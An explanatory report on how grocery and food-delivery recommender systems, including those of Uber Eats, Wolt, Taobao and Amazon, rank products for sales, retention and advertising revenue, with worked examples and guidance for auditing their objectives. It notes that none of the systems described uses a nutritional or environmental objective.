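# Recommendation systems optimised for sales and engagement rather than health or sustainability

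## How a shopping site decides what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will do. Online supermarkets, marketplaces such as Amazon and Taobao, and delivery apps such as Uber Eats use them because a catalogue of thousands or millions of products does not fit on a phone screen. Most modern systems rely on a statistical model trained on records of what past shoppers clicked and bought, rather than on hand-written rules such as "show butter next to bread".

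Every such system has an objective, which is the quantity its engineers design it to maximise, such as orders, revenue or time spent. What a company wants to increase is often slow or hard to measure, so the engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, they use clicks as a proxy for satisfaction because clicks are easier to measure. A proxy is useful only if it closely tracks what it stands in for, and a click on a picture of a doughnut is fairly weak evidence that the shopper will be glad to have eaten one.

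### One visit, from catalogue to page

Shopping sites usually choose what to show in two steps, according to *Information Discovery in E-commerce*, a survey of the field by Ren, He and colleagues (2025). A fast, crude model first scans the whole catalogue and keeps a few hundred candidates. A slower, more accurate model then scores each candidate, typically by the estimated chance of a click or an order, and sorts them. Many sites add a third step, re-ranking, which reorders the list to serve another aim. Ren and colleagues give variety, novelty and fairness as examples, and *E2E-GRec* (2025) adds making money.

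Delivery apps follow the same pattern with fewer candidates. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (Kurovski, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wolt, a delivery company that belongs to DoorDash and operates in more than 30 countries, ranks stores. The candidates are the shops and restaurants that can deliver to the user's address at that moment, which depends on distance, opening hours and available couriers. A neural network scores each store using the user's past orders. A second model combines that score with inputs such as the store's rating, its past conversion rate, the delivery price and the user's recent clicks to produce the final ranking. The process takes about 60 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests. None of the inputs named in the paper describes what the food is made of.

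Different models then fill different parts of the page. At Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, much of the storefront consists of rows of products, one row per category. *GrocLM* (Zhong, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system first predicts the categories, such as apples, and then picks products for them. If the shopper types a search, the query narrows the candidates and a ranking model sorts the matches. Some places in the rows and search results are sponsored, meaning a brand has paid for them.

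"Bought together" suggestions come from records of joint purchases, but products bought together don't always go together. People buy dog food and cat food in one order, for example, without either being an accessory to the other. In *Beyond Co-purchase Relation*, Osowska-Kurczab, Nazarko and colleagues (2026) had annotators label pairs of products from orders on Allegro, a Polish marketplace, and only 36% of the unfiltered pairs went together. Keeping only pairs from the same department but different categories raised the share to 61%. Allegro also favours suggestions from the seller of the first product, to encourage joint orders that can ship in one parcel.

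Last come the prompts at checkout, where the commercial arithmetic is easiest to see. Heng (2026), in *StoBasket*, works through a basket of burger patties and buns. Offering premium patties in place of regular ones is an upsell: it displaces a product, so the shop gains only the difference between the two margins, $3.00 minus $1.50. Offering cheddar is a cross-sell: nothing leaves the basket, so the shop gains cheddar's whole margin of $1.20. If half of shoppers accept the premium patties, and showing the offer costs 10 cents in screen space and attention, the offer is worth

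0.5 × $1.50 − $0.10 = $0.65.

If one shopper in ten takes the cheddar, the margin is $1.20 and showing the offer costs 5 cents, the offer is worth 0.1 × $1.20 − $0.05 = $0.07. These numbers are illustrative, and Heng tested the method in simulations on public shopping data, not in a live shop. Whether the next prompt is for bacon or a bag of salad depends only on margin, display cost and the chance of acceptance. The formula does not include salt content.

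### Where the predictions come from

Collaborative filtering infers a person's tastes from the behaviour of similar customers. If many people who buy oat milk and rye bread also buy a particular hummus, the site will recommend that hummus to a new customer who buys the first two. The method needs no information about the products themselves. Content-based filtering uses product descriptions instead, so someone who buys strawberry yoghurt sees other products with similar ingredients or from the same category. In *A machine learning algorithm for personalized healthy and sustainable grocery product recommendations*, Jansen and Bennin describe both methods, as well as hybrids that use one to make up for the weaknesses of the other.

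Matrix factorisation, a standard form of collaborative filtering, gives every shopper and every product a short list of numbers. To predict a shopper's interest in a product, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. For example, if each list has two numbers, a shopper with (0.9, 0.1) and an oat milk with (0.8, 0.2) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The same shopper and a sausage with (0.1, 0.9) give 0.18, so the oat milk goes higher on the page. Training adjusts the numbers, without anyone deciding what they mean, until the predictions fit past behaviour as closely as possible.

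Groceries also call for next-basket prediction, which means using the sequence of a customer's past baskets to predict everything in the next one. This is easier than it sounds because people often buy the same things. In one grocery company's data, used in *CASE* (2026), the average customer had 43 baskets on record with nearly 12 items in each. Ren and colleagues point out that the products a person has bought before usually number in the low hundreds, while those they have never bought may exceed 50,000. To be accurate, a system should therefore mostly predict repeat purchases.

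Amazon's grocery business has ranked categories by how often each customer bought from them before. *T-REX* (Mokhtari, Asif and Zubatiy, 2026) found that even advanced neural networks struggled to beat this simple method consistently. The paper's own model beat it on average, with the largest gains for small baskets, but the two performed about the same for customers with eight to ten or more past sessions.

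Some systems suggest only the kinds of product a customer has bought before. For a restocking feature, Zhong and colleagues limited the model to categories the customer had already bought from, and customers added 7.5% more products to the cart per suggestion shown than with the previous model. This is a sensible way to remind someone to buy milk, but a shopper who has never bought lentils will not see them there. Researchers usually test recommendation models by hiding each customer's last basket and scoring how much of it the model predicts. This also discourages new suggestions, because a healthier product that the customer would have liked but did not buy that week counts as a mistake.

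### How the loop closes

Few shoppers rate their groceries, so the models learn from logs of what the app showed, what the user clicked and what the user bought. Wolt's final ranking model trains on four weeks of such logs. A purchase gets the highest score, a click without a purchase gets a lower one, and a store that the user saw and ignored gets zero. The training data exclude stores that the user never saw and every session that ended without an order, so a session in which someone looked through the whole page, disliked all of it and left adds no data.

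Wolt retrains its models every day, mainly to include new stores. Each day's orders go into the data for later rankings. Products near the top sell partly because of their position, and those sales make them look popular, so the next model ranks them highly again.

The cause is position bias, the tendency to choose items shown higher on a page whatever their merit. Uber (2023) measured it on Uber Eats by shuffling a large part of the home page at random for a small share of users. After a shuffle, the stores in first place are on average no more appealing than the stores further down, so any difference in orders must come from something other than relevance. Users still ordered more from the top. Uber's engineers describe this with a simple formula:

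chance of an order = chance that the user looks at the item × chance of an order once the user has looked.

In an illustrative example, the first factor, the viewing weight, is 1.0 for the first place, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. Three yoghurts fill these places, 1,000 people visit, and a person who looks at a yoghurt buys it one time in ten.

| Place | Viewing weight | Orders if all three yoghurts appeal equally | Orders if the third yoghurt sells to 15% of those who look |
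|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| Third | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |

A model that treats raw sales as a measure of quality will rate the first yoghurt two and a half times as high as the third, although the two are equally good. In the last column, the third yoghurt is the best of all but still sells far less than the first. Real weights differ from page to page. Uber found that the size of the effect depends on the phone's operating system and on whether a store appears alone or in a row of others, so anyone auditing a particular app would have to measure the weights in that app.

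Companies can correct for this, and have good commercial reasons to. Uber trained a model with two parts, one to estimate the chance that a user looks at a store and the other to estimate the chance that the user orders after looking. It then ranked stores by the second estimate alone, and orders per user went up. The correction removes an error in predicting orders, but the aim is still to get more orders.

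A company can choose, to a fair extent, how strongly its recommender favours customers' old habits. Wolt wanted people to try new restaurants, so its engineers gave first-time orders more weight in training than repeat orders. In the first live test, the rate of first orders from a store rose by 5.5%, and the share of visits ending in an order rose slightly too. A later version favoured new restaurants more strongly. It was worse at predicting repeat orders in five of the six countries that Kurovski and colleagues report, but overall conversion did not change significantly.

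### How companies keep score

The Wolt results come from A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a service and compare the outcomes. Companies base nearly every claim about their recommenders on such tests, so it matters which measures the tests use.

The first group of measures covers engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, session length and return visits. Click-through rate, for instance, is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the app showed it. Conversion rate is more closely tied to sales. It is the share of visits that end in a purchase, or of viewers who buy, but companies calculate it differently. Uber divides orders by the number of times a store appeared on the screen, which gives a very different figure from orders per visit.

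The choice of denominator can make a modest result look very large. The Brazilian delivery app iFood ran a series of tests on the collections of dishes and restaurants it recommends, and *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (2025) reports a 97% rise in conversion for the recommendation cards. Conversion rose by 4.5% on the home page and by 1.4% across the app. In a final test of all the changes, total orders rose by 0.4%. These figures can all be correct, most likely because many of the people who ordered through a card would otherwise have ordered some other way.

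Gross merchandise value (GMV) is the total value of goods sold through a platform. Delivery firms call a similar figure gross bookings. GMV is larger than the platform's own revenue because most of the money usually goes to the sellers. In a Taobao test, *ReaSeq* (2025) counts paid orders for the products a user clicked, up to one day after the click, which is much too short a period to measure any effect on the user's diet.

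A guardrail is a limit that a secondary measure must not cross while a site tries to raise its main objective. *UGR* (2026) reports an example, also from Taobao, in which a new ranking model ran for more than two weeks on at least 5% of the traffic to the site's "Guess You Like" page. Transactions rose by 3.29% and GMV by 2.10%. The guardrails it reports protect advertising. The team checked two advertising measures, which moved by +0.08% and −0.93%, both within the limits. The same method would work for the salt content or carbon footprint of the average basket if someone measured it.

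### Why food is a telling case

People rarely buy a television but choose food every day, so bad food recommendations can affect them repeatedly. Elsweiler, Hauptmann and Trattner (2022) note in *Food Recommender Systems* that people make many food choices from habit, without thinking about the consequences. Grocery recommenders predict these habitual choices best. Jansen and Bennin argue that such systems, which retailers typically design to drive sales, reinforce people's existing eating habits. They offer this as background and did not measure it, but it is what one would expect from the mechanics above, since a ranking that reproduces last month's basket also reproduces the sugar and beef in it.

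Food delivery platforms have a large reach, with DoorDash and Wolt together serving more than 56 million users a month as of December 2025. Elsweiler and colleagues list obesity, diabetes, high blood pressure, heart disease and cancer among the serious health problems that researchers have associated with diet. Nutritionists have developed several formulas for scoring how healthy a basket is.

*Greenhouse gas emissions from agrifood systems*, a statistical brief from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, puts the emissions from producing, distributing, eating and disposing of food at 16.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2023. That was 32% of all emissions from human activity, or about two tonnes per person. Livestock was the largest component at 4.3 billion tonnes, while packaging, transport and retail together came to 1.4 billion. A delivery app can reduce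 its transport emissions by buying electric vans, but its ranking, which helps decide whether the burger or the bean chilli comes first, can affect the larger emissions from livestock.

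## Finding out what a recommender is optimised for

Anyone who wants to know why an app puts the burger above the bean chilli has to find the app's objective, and companies seldom state it in one place. A reviewer can usually piece it together from four things:

- what the model predicts, for example clicks, orders or repeat orders
- how the final score combines these predictions, and what else goes into it
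- which measures decide whether a new version passes its A/B test
- which measures serve as guardrails, and how firmly the company holds to them

An internal reviewer can look up what a recommender is optimised for in the code and the launch records. An outsider has to rely mostly on papers and blog posts by the companies' engineers. These are better evidence than one might expect, because the engineers write for other engineers and are fairly open about what they count as success.

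### Three objectives, three rankings

Knowing a recommender's predictions is not enough to tell what it is optimised for, because a shop can use the same predictions to produce very different pages. Suppose an online supermarket has to decide the order of three snacks in a row. The numbers are illustrative.

| Product | Chance of purchase | Price | Margin | Expected revenue per viewer | Expected margin per viewer |
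|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 0.10 | $2.00 | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.060 |
| Apples | 0.08 | $1.50 | $0.30 | $0.12 | $0.024 |
| Nuts | 0.06 | $4.00 | $0.80 | $0.24 | $0.048 |

The last two columns are the chance of purchase multiplied by the price and by the margin, respectively. If the shop ranks by chance of purchase, the order is crisps, apples, nuts. If it ranks by expected revenue, the order is nuts, crisps, apples. If it ranks by expected margin, the order is crisps, nuts, apples.

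Apples never come first. They would lead the margin ranking only if the shop earned more than $0.75 on a $1.50 bag. The revenue ranking puts nuts above crisps, which is probably better for the shopper, but it does so only because nuts are expensive.

Working out the objective from the ranking is harder. Many companies blend several aims, so suppose the shop's score is the chance of purchase × (1 + w × price), where w is a weight that the engineers choose. When w is zero, the score ranks products by chance of purchase, and when w is above 1, it gives the same order as expected revenue. When w is between about 0.17 and 1, the order is crisps, nuts, apples, which is also the margin ranking. Someone who sees that order cannot tell whether the shop is ranking by margin or by a mixture of sales and revenue, even if they know every number in the table, and an outsider normally knows only the prices.

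### What Uber Eats predicts

*Recommending for a Multi-Sided Marketplace* (Wang, Tao and Zhang, 2024) gives the fullest public account of what a food app's recommender is optimised for. It describes a ranking for the Uber Eats home page that Uber tested in 2019 and then introduced worldwide. All three authors worked for Uber at the time.

Uber's previous ranking was optimised only for conversion. In *A Better Way to Make the Recommendations That Power Popular Platforms*, an article for Stanford's business school, Blumberg (2024) describes the worry that the app would therefore recommend popular restaurants too often and swamp them with orders. Deliveries would run late, couriers would lose tips, and new restaurants would get so little business that they might leave.

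The new ranking uses four quantities for each customer and restaurant:

- **Conversion (c):** the chance that the customer orders.
- **Retention (r):** the chance that a customer who orders will order through the app again within a set period. The experiment used 14 days, although the paper's list of definitions gives 28.
- **Basket value (b):** the expected size of the order in dollars.
- **Restaurant exploration (e):** how uncertain the system is about the restaurant's conversion rate.

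Wang and colleagues chose these because they fit the platform's long-term profitability, give a reasonably clear signal and are few enough to manage. They considered customer satisfaction but left it out because very few people answer the surveys, and those who do are not typical. They use retention as a proxy for satisfaction instead.

Exploration needs some explanation, since it turns out to matter a lot. The system starts by assuming that a restaurant converts about 2% of the people who see it, and becomes more certain as data come in. Its uncertainty is

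e = √[ (2 + orders) × (98 + views − orders) ÷ ((100 + views)² × (101 + views)) ].

A restaurant that nobody has seen gets e = 0.0139. One with 10,000 views and 200 orders gets 0.0014, a tenth as much. The count covers only the last 120 days, so a restaurant that nobody sees for a few months is treated as uncertain again and has another chance of being shown.

The home page mixes single restaurants with rows such as "Popular near you", so the system has to score both on the same scale. It does this by estimating the chance that a row leads to an order, assuming that people look along the row from left to right and may give up at any point. If the first restaurant has a 3% chance of an order and the second 2%, and half of the people who don't order from the first go on to look at the second, the row's chance of an order is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.02, or about 4%.

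### From four predictions to one score

The method that combines the four quantities is constrained optimisation, which means making one quantity as large as possible while keeping others above a minimum. It works like this:

1. A ranking plan gives every customer and restaurant a number x, the probability of recommending that restaurant to that customer. Each customer's numbers add up to 1.
2. Every plan has four expected totals, which come from adding up over all customers and restaurants. Orders (C) are the sum of x × c, bookings (B) the sum of x × c × b, repeat custom (R) the sum of x × c × r, and exploration (E) the sum of x × e. Basket value and retention are multiplied by c because they count only if the customer orders.
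3. B\*, R\* and E\* are the highest bookings, repeat custom and exploration that any plan could reach if it pursued that aim alone.
4. The best plan is the one with the largest C for which B ≥ αb × B\*, R ≥ αr × R\* and E ≥ αe × E\*. Each α is a number between 0 and 1. With αb at 0.9, for example, the plan must keep at least 90% of the highest attainable bookings.
5. Solving this for millions of customers and thousands of restaurants takes far too long while someone is waiting for a page to load. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for plans that stray far from showing everything equally often. This gives the problem an exact solution on paper, and sorting by that solution produces the same order as sorting by a simple score:

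score = c + λr × c × r + λb × c × b + λe × e.

The three λs are weights, and a stricter minimum produces a larger weight. In theory the engineers would choose the minimums and calculate the weights from them. That calculation also requires too much computation at Uber's scale, so in practice they set the weights directly and never specify the minimums. An auditor could easily miss this, because the paper's equations include minimums for bookings and retention that the working system doesn't enforce.

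The final weights were 0.6 for retention, 0.002 for basket value and 1.3 for exploration. With these numbers the formula becomes

score = c × (1 + 0.6r + 0.002b) + 1.3e.

Suppose an established burger restaurant has a 2% chance of an order and a new salad bar has a 1.6% chance. Both have an average basket of $20 and a retention chance of 0.5, so the bracket is 1.34 for each. The burger restaurant, which has 10,000 views, scores 0.029. The salad bar scores 0.040 and ranks higher because nearly half of its score is the bonus for being new, which a new burger restaurant would also get. If the salad bar's conversion rate is still 1.6% after 10,000 views, it scores 0.023 and drops below the burger restaurant.

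The formula also gives basket value little weight. A restaurant whose orders are $10 larger gets a bracket of 1.36 instead of 1.34, a difference of 1.5%. When Wang and colleagues adjust the weights for how much each quantity varies, conversion comes to 0.0211, exploration to 0.0142, retention to 0.0028 and basket value to 0.0002. This version of Uber Eats mainly pushed whatever people were likely to order, plus new restaurants, and did little to push expensive meals.

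### What the experiment found

Uber tested the system for 28 days in June 2019 on 2% of its customers worldwide. One group got the four objectives without the new method for scoring rows, another got the new method with conversion as the only objective, and a third got the full system. The control group kept the old ranking. A dash in the table means the paper reports no significant change.

| Change from the old ranking | Four objectives only | New row method only | Full system |
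|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | – | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| Basket value | +0.5% | – | +0.5% |
| Retention | +0.7% | – | +0.7% |
| Orders per customer | +0.8% | – | +0.9% |
| New restaurants' share of orders | +100% | – | +108% |
| Weekly revenue | +$1.3 million | +$1.1 million | +$1.5 million |

Blumberg explains that the $1.5 million is an estimate of what Uber would have gained if all customers had had the new system, scaled up from the 2% who did. Wang and colleagues had to leave out the conversion rates and order numbers for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The doubling for new restaurants was also small in absolute terms, since these restaurants took less than 0.3% of orders.

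Uber's choice between the versions is good evidence of its real objective. The row method alone raised conversion by 1.5%, three times as much as the full system. Uber would have launched it if only conversion mattered, but it launched the full system, which brought more repeat orders, larger baskets and $0.4 million more a week. Uber did limit how much conversion it would give up, which works as a guardrail, although Wang and colleagues do not call it one. They say that the company would accept a loss too small to detect if the other measures improved substantially, and the test groups were large enough to detect a relative change of 0.15%.

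They also tried larger weights on basket value. At 0.01, five times the final weight, the average basket grew by 2.2% and conversion fell by 0.8%, compared with no weight. At 0.1, the average basket shrank by 0.4%, customers searched more and scrolled further before ordering, and retention of new customers fell by 2.7%. This was probably because expensive restaurants filled the top of the page, so regular customers looked past them and newcomers concluded that they could not afford the app. Simulations on past data had not predicted any of this. A reviewer therefore needs to see the live results as well as the weights, because a large weight on an outcome does not guarantee more of it.

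### Whether any of this concerns nutrition

Neither the four objectives nor the measures in the experiment concern what the food contains. If a grilled-fish restaurant and a fried-chicken restaurant have the same values for the four objectives, they get the same score. Wang and colleagues list the ten most important of about 200 inputs for each of their three main prediction models, and these are things like past orders, time of day, delivery time and average basket value.

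Blumberg mentions a row of healthy food on the page called "Healthy Eats". It is one of about 120 rows that Uber's product managers drew up, all ranked by the same score. It moves up for customers who are likely to order from it and down for everyone else, so it is useful to people who already want healthy food.

Uber has since rebuilt the prediction model. *Next-Gen Restaurant Recommendation with Generative Modeling and Real-Time Features* (Chen, Chen and Patel, 2026) describes a neural network that uses the sequence of a customer's past clicks and orders to predict the chance of an order and the chance of a click. It uses customer activity from a few seconds ago, whereas the old data were often a day or more out of date. The page it serves is also expanding into groceries, alcohol and other retail goods.

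Chen and colleagues mention no nutritional objective or guardrail. They want to extend the model to each customer's whole history so it can separate "transient cravings" from lasting tastes. That distinction could be very useful for a healthier ranking, but they do not say whether the page should then serve the cravings or the lasting tastes. They also publish no weights or A/B test figures. Retention, basket value and exploration may still enter the final score at a later step, or Uber may have dropped them.

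### What other companies count

Meituan, a Chinese company that delivers food and sells other local services, optimises more directly for sales. *MTFM* (Song, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model for several parts of its app. The model predicts clicks, purchases and, for discount packages, whether the customer redeems the coupon within 30 minutes or within 24 hours. Redemption is about as close as any of these companies comes to measuring whether somebody ate the food. In A/B tests, orders rose by 2.98% in the coupon section and by 1.45% in a section for individual dishes. Click-through rate and conversion, the only other business measures, also rose. Meituan also uses conversion to judge its hotel search, where *MT-STAR* (Mo, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0.26% rise.

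Taobao's system shows why a reviewer should check how a recommender builds live pages as well as how it is trained. In the training data that *UGR* describes, a product earns one point if the user clicks on it or looks at it for more than three seconds, and two more if the user buys it. When the system builds a live page, it also adds an amount for each advertisement, based on the advertiser's bid and the chance of a click. It then produces four short lists, and a separate program picks one of them. *UGR* does not explain how that program chooses, so part of the objective remains unknown. The two advertising guardrails in Taobao's A/B test were the share of advertisements on the page and the amount that advertisers spent.

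iFood compared clicks with purchases as training data and chose purchases, because clicks mostly reflected browsing. One of its inputs does concern diet. According to *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood*, the model checks whether a collection is vegan and whether the user is a vegan. This helps it predict what vegans will buy and has no effect on what it offers to anyone else.

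The results of an older experiment at an online grocer look better for shoppers. Scherpinski and Lessmann (2021), in *Personalization in E-Grocery*, argued that the usual short list of recommendations is of little help to someone with a long shopping list. In their example, if an order contains 70 different products and the shopper wants 12% of the products recommended, the ranking needs at least 584 products to cover the order. They therefore ranked thousands of products for each customer and compared this with a short personalised list in a randomised field test. The long ranking cut their measure of information overload by 29.4% and search time by 3.3 seconds per product, and raised revenue by 7%.

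The system benefits customers by saving them time, but it does so by first showing them the products they are likely to want, whatever those products are. Scherpinski and Lessmann explicitly exclude health-based recommendations from their study.

| System | What the model learns from or predicts | Measures of success | Guardrail or similar limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber Eats, 2019 test | Orders, repeat orders, basket value, uncertainty about restaurants | Conversion, retention, basket value, orders per customer, new restaurants' share | No detectable loss of conversion | Wang and colleagues |
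| Uber Eats, 2026 | Orders, clicks | No figures published | None mentioned | Chen and colleagues |
| Meituan | Clicks, purchases, coupon redemption | Click-through rate, conversion, orders | None mentioned | Song and colleagues |
| Taobao | Clicks, views over three seconds, purchases | Page views, clicks, transactions, GMV | Share of advertisements, advertisers' spending | *UGR* |
| Wolt | Purchases, clicks | Conversion, first orders from a store | Ranking quality for repeat orders | Kurovski and colleagues |
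| iFood | Purchases | Conversion on cards, home page and app | None mentioned | *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* |

No entry in the table concerns nutrition, and none concerns the environment either.

Guardrails also differ in how firm they are. Wolt blocks a new model from going live if it fails to beat a simple benchmark at predicting first orders from a store. If the model gets worse at predicting repeat orders, the official guardrail, the engineers only get a warning. They aimed to keep repeat-order performance within 15% of the previous system's. No setting met that limit in Germany, where the second version of the model did 27.3% worse in tests on past data. Wolt still put that version into production in early 2026.

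Advertising revenue fell in two of Wolt's three live tests, and Wolt also launched those versions. Kurovski and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign that the new ranking worked better than the older model behind the advertisements. Both decisions may well have been right, but they show why a reviewer should ask any company that announces a guardrail for salt or sugar what happens when a new version crosses it.

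### What retention and satisfaction leave out

A company could reply that it looks beyond the next sale because it also optimises for retention and satisfaction, and people do not go back to an app that serves them badly. This is partly right, since retention reflects cold food, late couriers and disappointing restaurants, all of which a pure conversion objective can miss. In Uber's test with the very large weight on basket value, the harm showed up in the retention of new customers. Wang told Blumberg that short-term engagement goals can lead to "more clickbaity, poor content", and wants systems that give people a more fulfilling long-term experience.

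Retention in these systems nevertheless means another order within two weeks or a month. By this measure, someone who orders a burger and chips three times a week is an excellent customer, while someone who decides to cook more at home counts as a loss, even if they are delighted with the decision. Satisfaction surveys would add information about taste, price and service, but most people cannot accurately taste how much salt a meal contains, and a meal can be very satisfying and still be bad to eat every day.

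The tests are also too short to show whether a ranking makes heart disease or type 2 diabetes more common, because these diseases take years to develop. Uber regards a 28-day experiment as long-term. Wolt's tests ran for two or three weeks, iFood's for two to four, and Taobao's for a little over two.

Healthier food might improve retention, because people who feel better for what they eat might stay with the app that sold it to them. If so, an objective with enough weight on retention would favour healthier food without anyone intending it. None of these papers tests this. Uber had the data to look for such a link, at least roughly, but its weight on retention was small and its window was 14 days, so any effect on the ranking would probably have been slight. Repeat purchases also may not show what people really want, but that is a question about welfare rather than about reading an objective.

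### How far to trust the published accounts

A paper describes a system at one moment. Uber ran its experiment in 2019, and the paper came out in 2024. Wang told Blumberg in 2024 that the same framework still powered the recommendations, but by April 2026 the company had replaced the prediction model. Uber also had the right to remove confidential information from the paper. Companies have little reason to write about versions that failed, so published results are probably better than typical ones.

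The ranking model also determines only part of what appears on the page. Uber's product managers decide which rows exist and which restaurants qualify for each. At Wolt, the ranking that customers see includes paid placements that the model did not choose. A company could in principle apply a health rule outside the model and never mention it in a paper about ranking.

It would be surprising, though, if several of these papers had left out a nutritional guardrail that existed. The engineers list guardrails for advertising and page response times in some detail, and a nutritional one would be good publicity. The systems that these papers cover most likely had none. For any particular app today, the absence of one is still only a strong presumption.

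An internal reviewer can ask for the score formula in current use, including its weights and anything that later steps add, and for the records of recent launch decisions, including the versions that the company tested and rejected. If the company rejected a version that raised retention but lowered that month's orders, that decision is better evidence of the recommender's objective than any statement about long-term customer value.

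## Finding out who pays for a recommendation

Payment often affects a ranking at the last step. Taobao's system, for example, adds an amount for each advertisement after its models make their predictions. Brands and restaurants can also pay in ways that don't appear in the score formula, so a reviewer needs to see contracts as well as code.

### How the money gets in

Manufacturers paid for good positions long before shops had websites. Trade promotion is money a manufacturer gives a retailer to sell more of its products, for example by funding a discount or paying for an end-of-aisle display. In *Navigating the online food environment*, Greenthal, Marx and colleagues (2024) write that manufacturers pay American grocers large amounts for prominent places, both online and in shops, and that the products are mostly unhealthy. They work for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer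 group that campaigns for healthier food, and are arguing for new rules. Audits of promoted products are therefore a better guide to how unhealthy those products are.

In a cooperative marketing agreement, the manufacturer and the retailer share the cost of a campaign. A cereal company might pay half the cost of a "back to school" page and have its products in the first row. One contract covers the whole campaign, so that row may have no separate price, and the page may carry no "sponsored" label.

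Sponsored places are easier to trace. A brand or restaurant buys a place in the search results or in a row of recommendations, often through an auction, and typically pays per click. Restaurants on delivery apps also pay a commission on each order. If an app ranks restaurants higher when they pay a higher commission, it is in effect selling places.

Payment can also affect unpaid rankings. If a brand buys first place for a month and the model is trained on the extra orders without correcting for the paid placement, it will probably rank the brand's product higher even after the brand stops paying.

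### What advertising is worth to a shop

Retail media is advertising that a shop or delivery app sells on its own pages. Amazon's advertising sales were $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 11% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). In the same quarter of 2023 they were about $12 billion. The 11% probably understates the trend, because Amazon's annual Prime Day sale moved into the second quarter. Amazon expects growth in the high teens for the fourth quarter, according to Rijo's *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (2026).

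These sums are large next to what Amazon earns from selling things. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) puts operating income for the quarter at $8.7 billion in North America and $1.6 billion internationally. These two divisions include the shops and the advertising, and advertising sales were nearly twice their combined operating income. Those sales are counted before costs, and some of the advertisements run on video rather than in the shops. But if Amazon keeps more than about 52 cents of each advertising dollar as profit, the rest of the two divisions lost money overall.

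Walmart now also reports its advertising results, according to the trade publication Marketing Dive. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the publication that retailers use high-margin advertising income to offset losses on products, physical shops and subscriptions.

Selling advertisements is most attractive where margins are thin, as they usually are in groceries. Suppose an online supermarket makes $2 of profit on a $100 basket, and brands pay it $1.50 for the advertisements the shopper clicks. If running the advertisements costs 30 cents, they add $1.20, raising its profit by 60%. The shop would have to sell another $60 of food to earn the same amount.

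Companies sometimes accept less advertising income for a better ranking, as Wolt did in two of its launches. But a grocer like the one in this example would need a strong reason to do so.

### How an auction fills a sponsored place

The traditional method keeps advertisements and unpaid results apart. A shop first decides how many places to sell, for example the top few or one in every N, then auctions those and ranks everything else by relevance or expected sales (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2020, *Optimally Integrating Ad Auction into E-Commerce Platforms*).

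The usual auction is a generalised second-price auction, in which the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the next advertiser. Many shops also take account of how likely people are to click. Suppose two brands want the same place on a search for "breakfast":

| | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Bid × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate cereal | $1.00 | 2% | $0.020 |
| Muesli | $0.60 | 5% | $0.030 |

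If only the bid counted, the chocolate cereal would win, its advertiser would pay $0.60 a click, and the shop would earn 1.2 cents per viewer. If the shop multiplies the bid by the chance of a click, the muesli wins. Its advertiser pays $0.40 a click, because 0.40 × 5% equals the cereal's $0.020, and the shop earns 2 cents per viewer. The shop therefore earns more by showing advertisements that people want to click, and this would be equally true if they wanted to click on the chocolate cereal.

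### The formula that mixes advertisements and sales

Li and colleagues wanted to get rid of the fixed places and let paid and unpaid products compete for every position. Their ranking maximises

α × advertising revenue + (1 − α) × GMV,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the company chooses. At 0, only sales count. At 1, only advertising does.

Suppose a sponsored biscuit and an unsponsored packet of oats compete for one place. The biscuit has expected sales of $0.12 per viewer and an expected fee of $0.05. The oats have expected sales of $0.20 and no fee. The biscuit scores 0.05α + 0.12(1 − α), and the oats score 0.20(1 − α).

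| α | Biscuit | Oats | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.200 | Oats |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.100 | Oats |
| 0.62 | 0.0766 | 0.0760 | Biscuit, barely |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.040 | Biscuit |

The scores are equal when 0.05α = 0.08(1 − α), which gives α = 0.08 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.62. If α is higher, the biscuit gets the place even though the oats would have sold two thirds more there.

A shop can reach an α of 0.62 without caring unusually much about advertising, because it keeps most of an advertising dollar and only a small part of a sales dollar. If it keeps 80 cents of each advertising dollar and 25 cents of each sales dollar, the first is worth 3.2 times as much to it as the second, which corresponds to an α of about 0.76. The oats then earn the shop 5 cents per viewer and the biscuit earns it 7, so a shop that simply wanted the most profit this week would show the biscuit.

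The example simplifies one thing. The fee depends on the auction, so the shop cannot know it in advance, and Li and colleagues put a "virtual value" in its place:

virtual value = v − (1 − F(v)) ÷ f(v).

Here v is what a click is worth to the advertiser, F(v) is the probability that an advertiser values a click at v or less, and f(v) is the corresponding probability density. If advertisers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, the formula gives 2v − 1, so a value of $0.80 counts as $0.60 and a value of $0.40 counts as minus $0.20. Values are reduced in this way because a shop that makes it easy for low bidders to win has to charge high bidders less.

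The unpaid products keep their relative order, and the method determines where to insert the paid ones. One search might therefore return five advertisements and another none. Li and colleagues tested this in numerical experiments rather than in a live shop.

Their second version maximises advertising revenue while holding GMV above a floor. Suppose 1,000 people will see the place. Showing oats to everyone brings $200 of sales, and each switch to the biscuit loses 8 cents of sales and gains 5 cents in fees. With a floor of $180, the shop can show the biscuit to 250 people and collect $12.50. With a floor of $120, it can show the biscuit to everyone and collect $50. Li and colleagues prove that the right choice of α turns the floor version into the first one. A company can therefore truthfully describe much the same ranking as balancing sales against advertising revenue or as protecting a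 minimum level of sales, so a reviewer should ask for the value of α or the floor.

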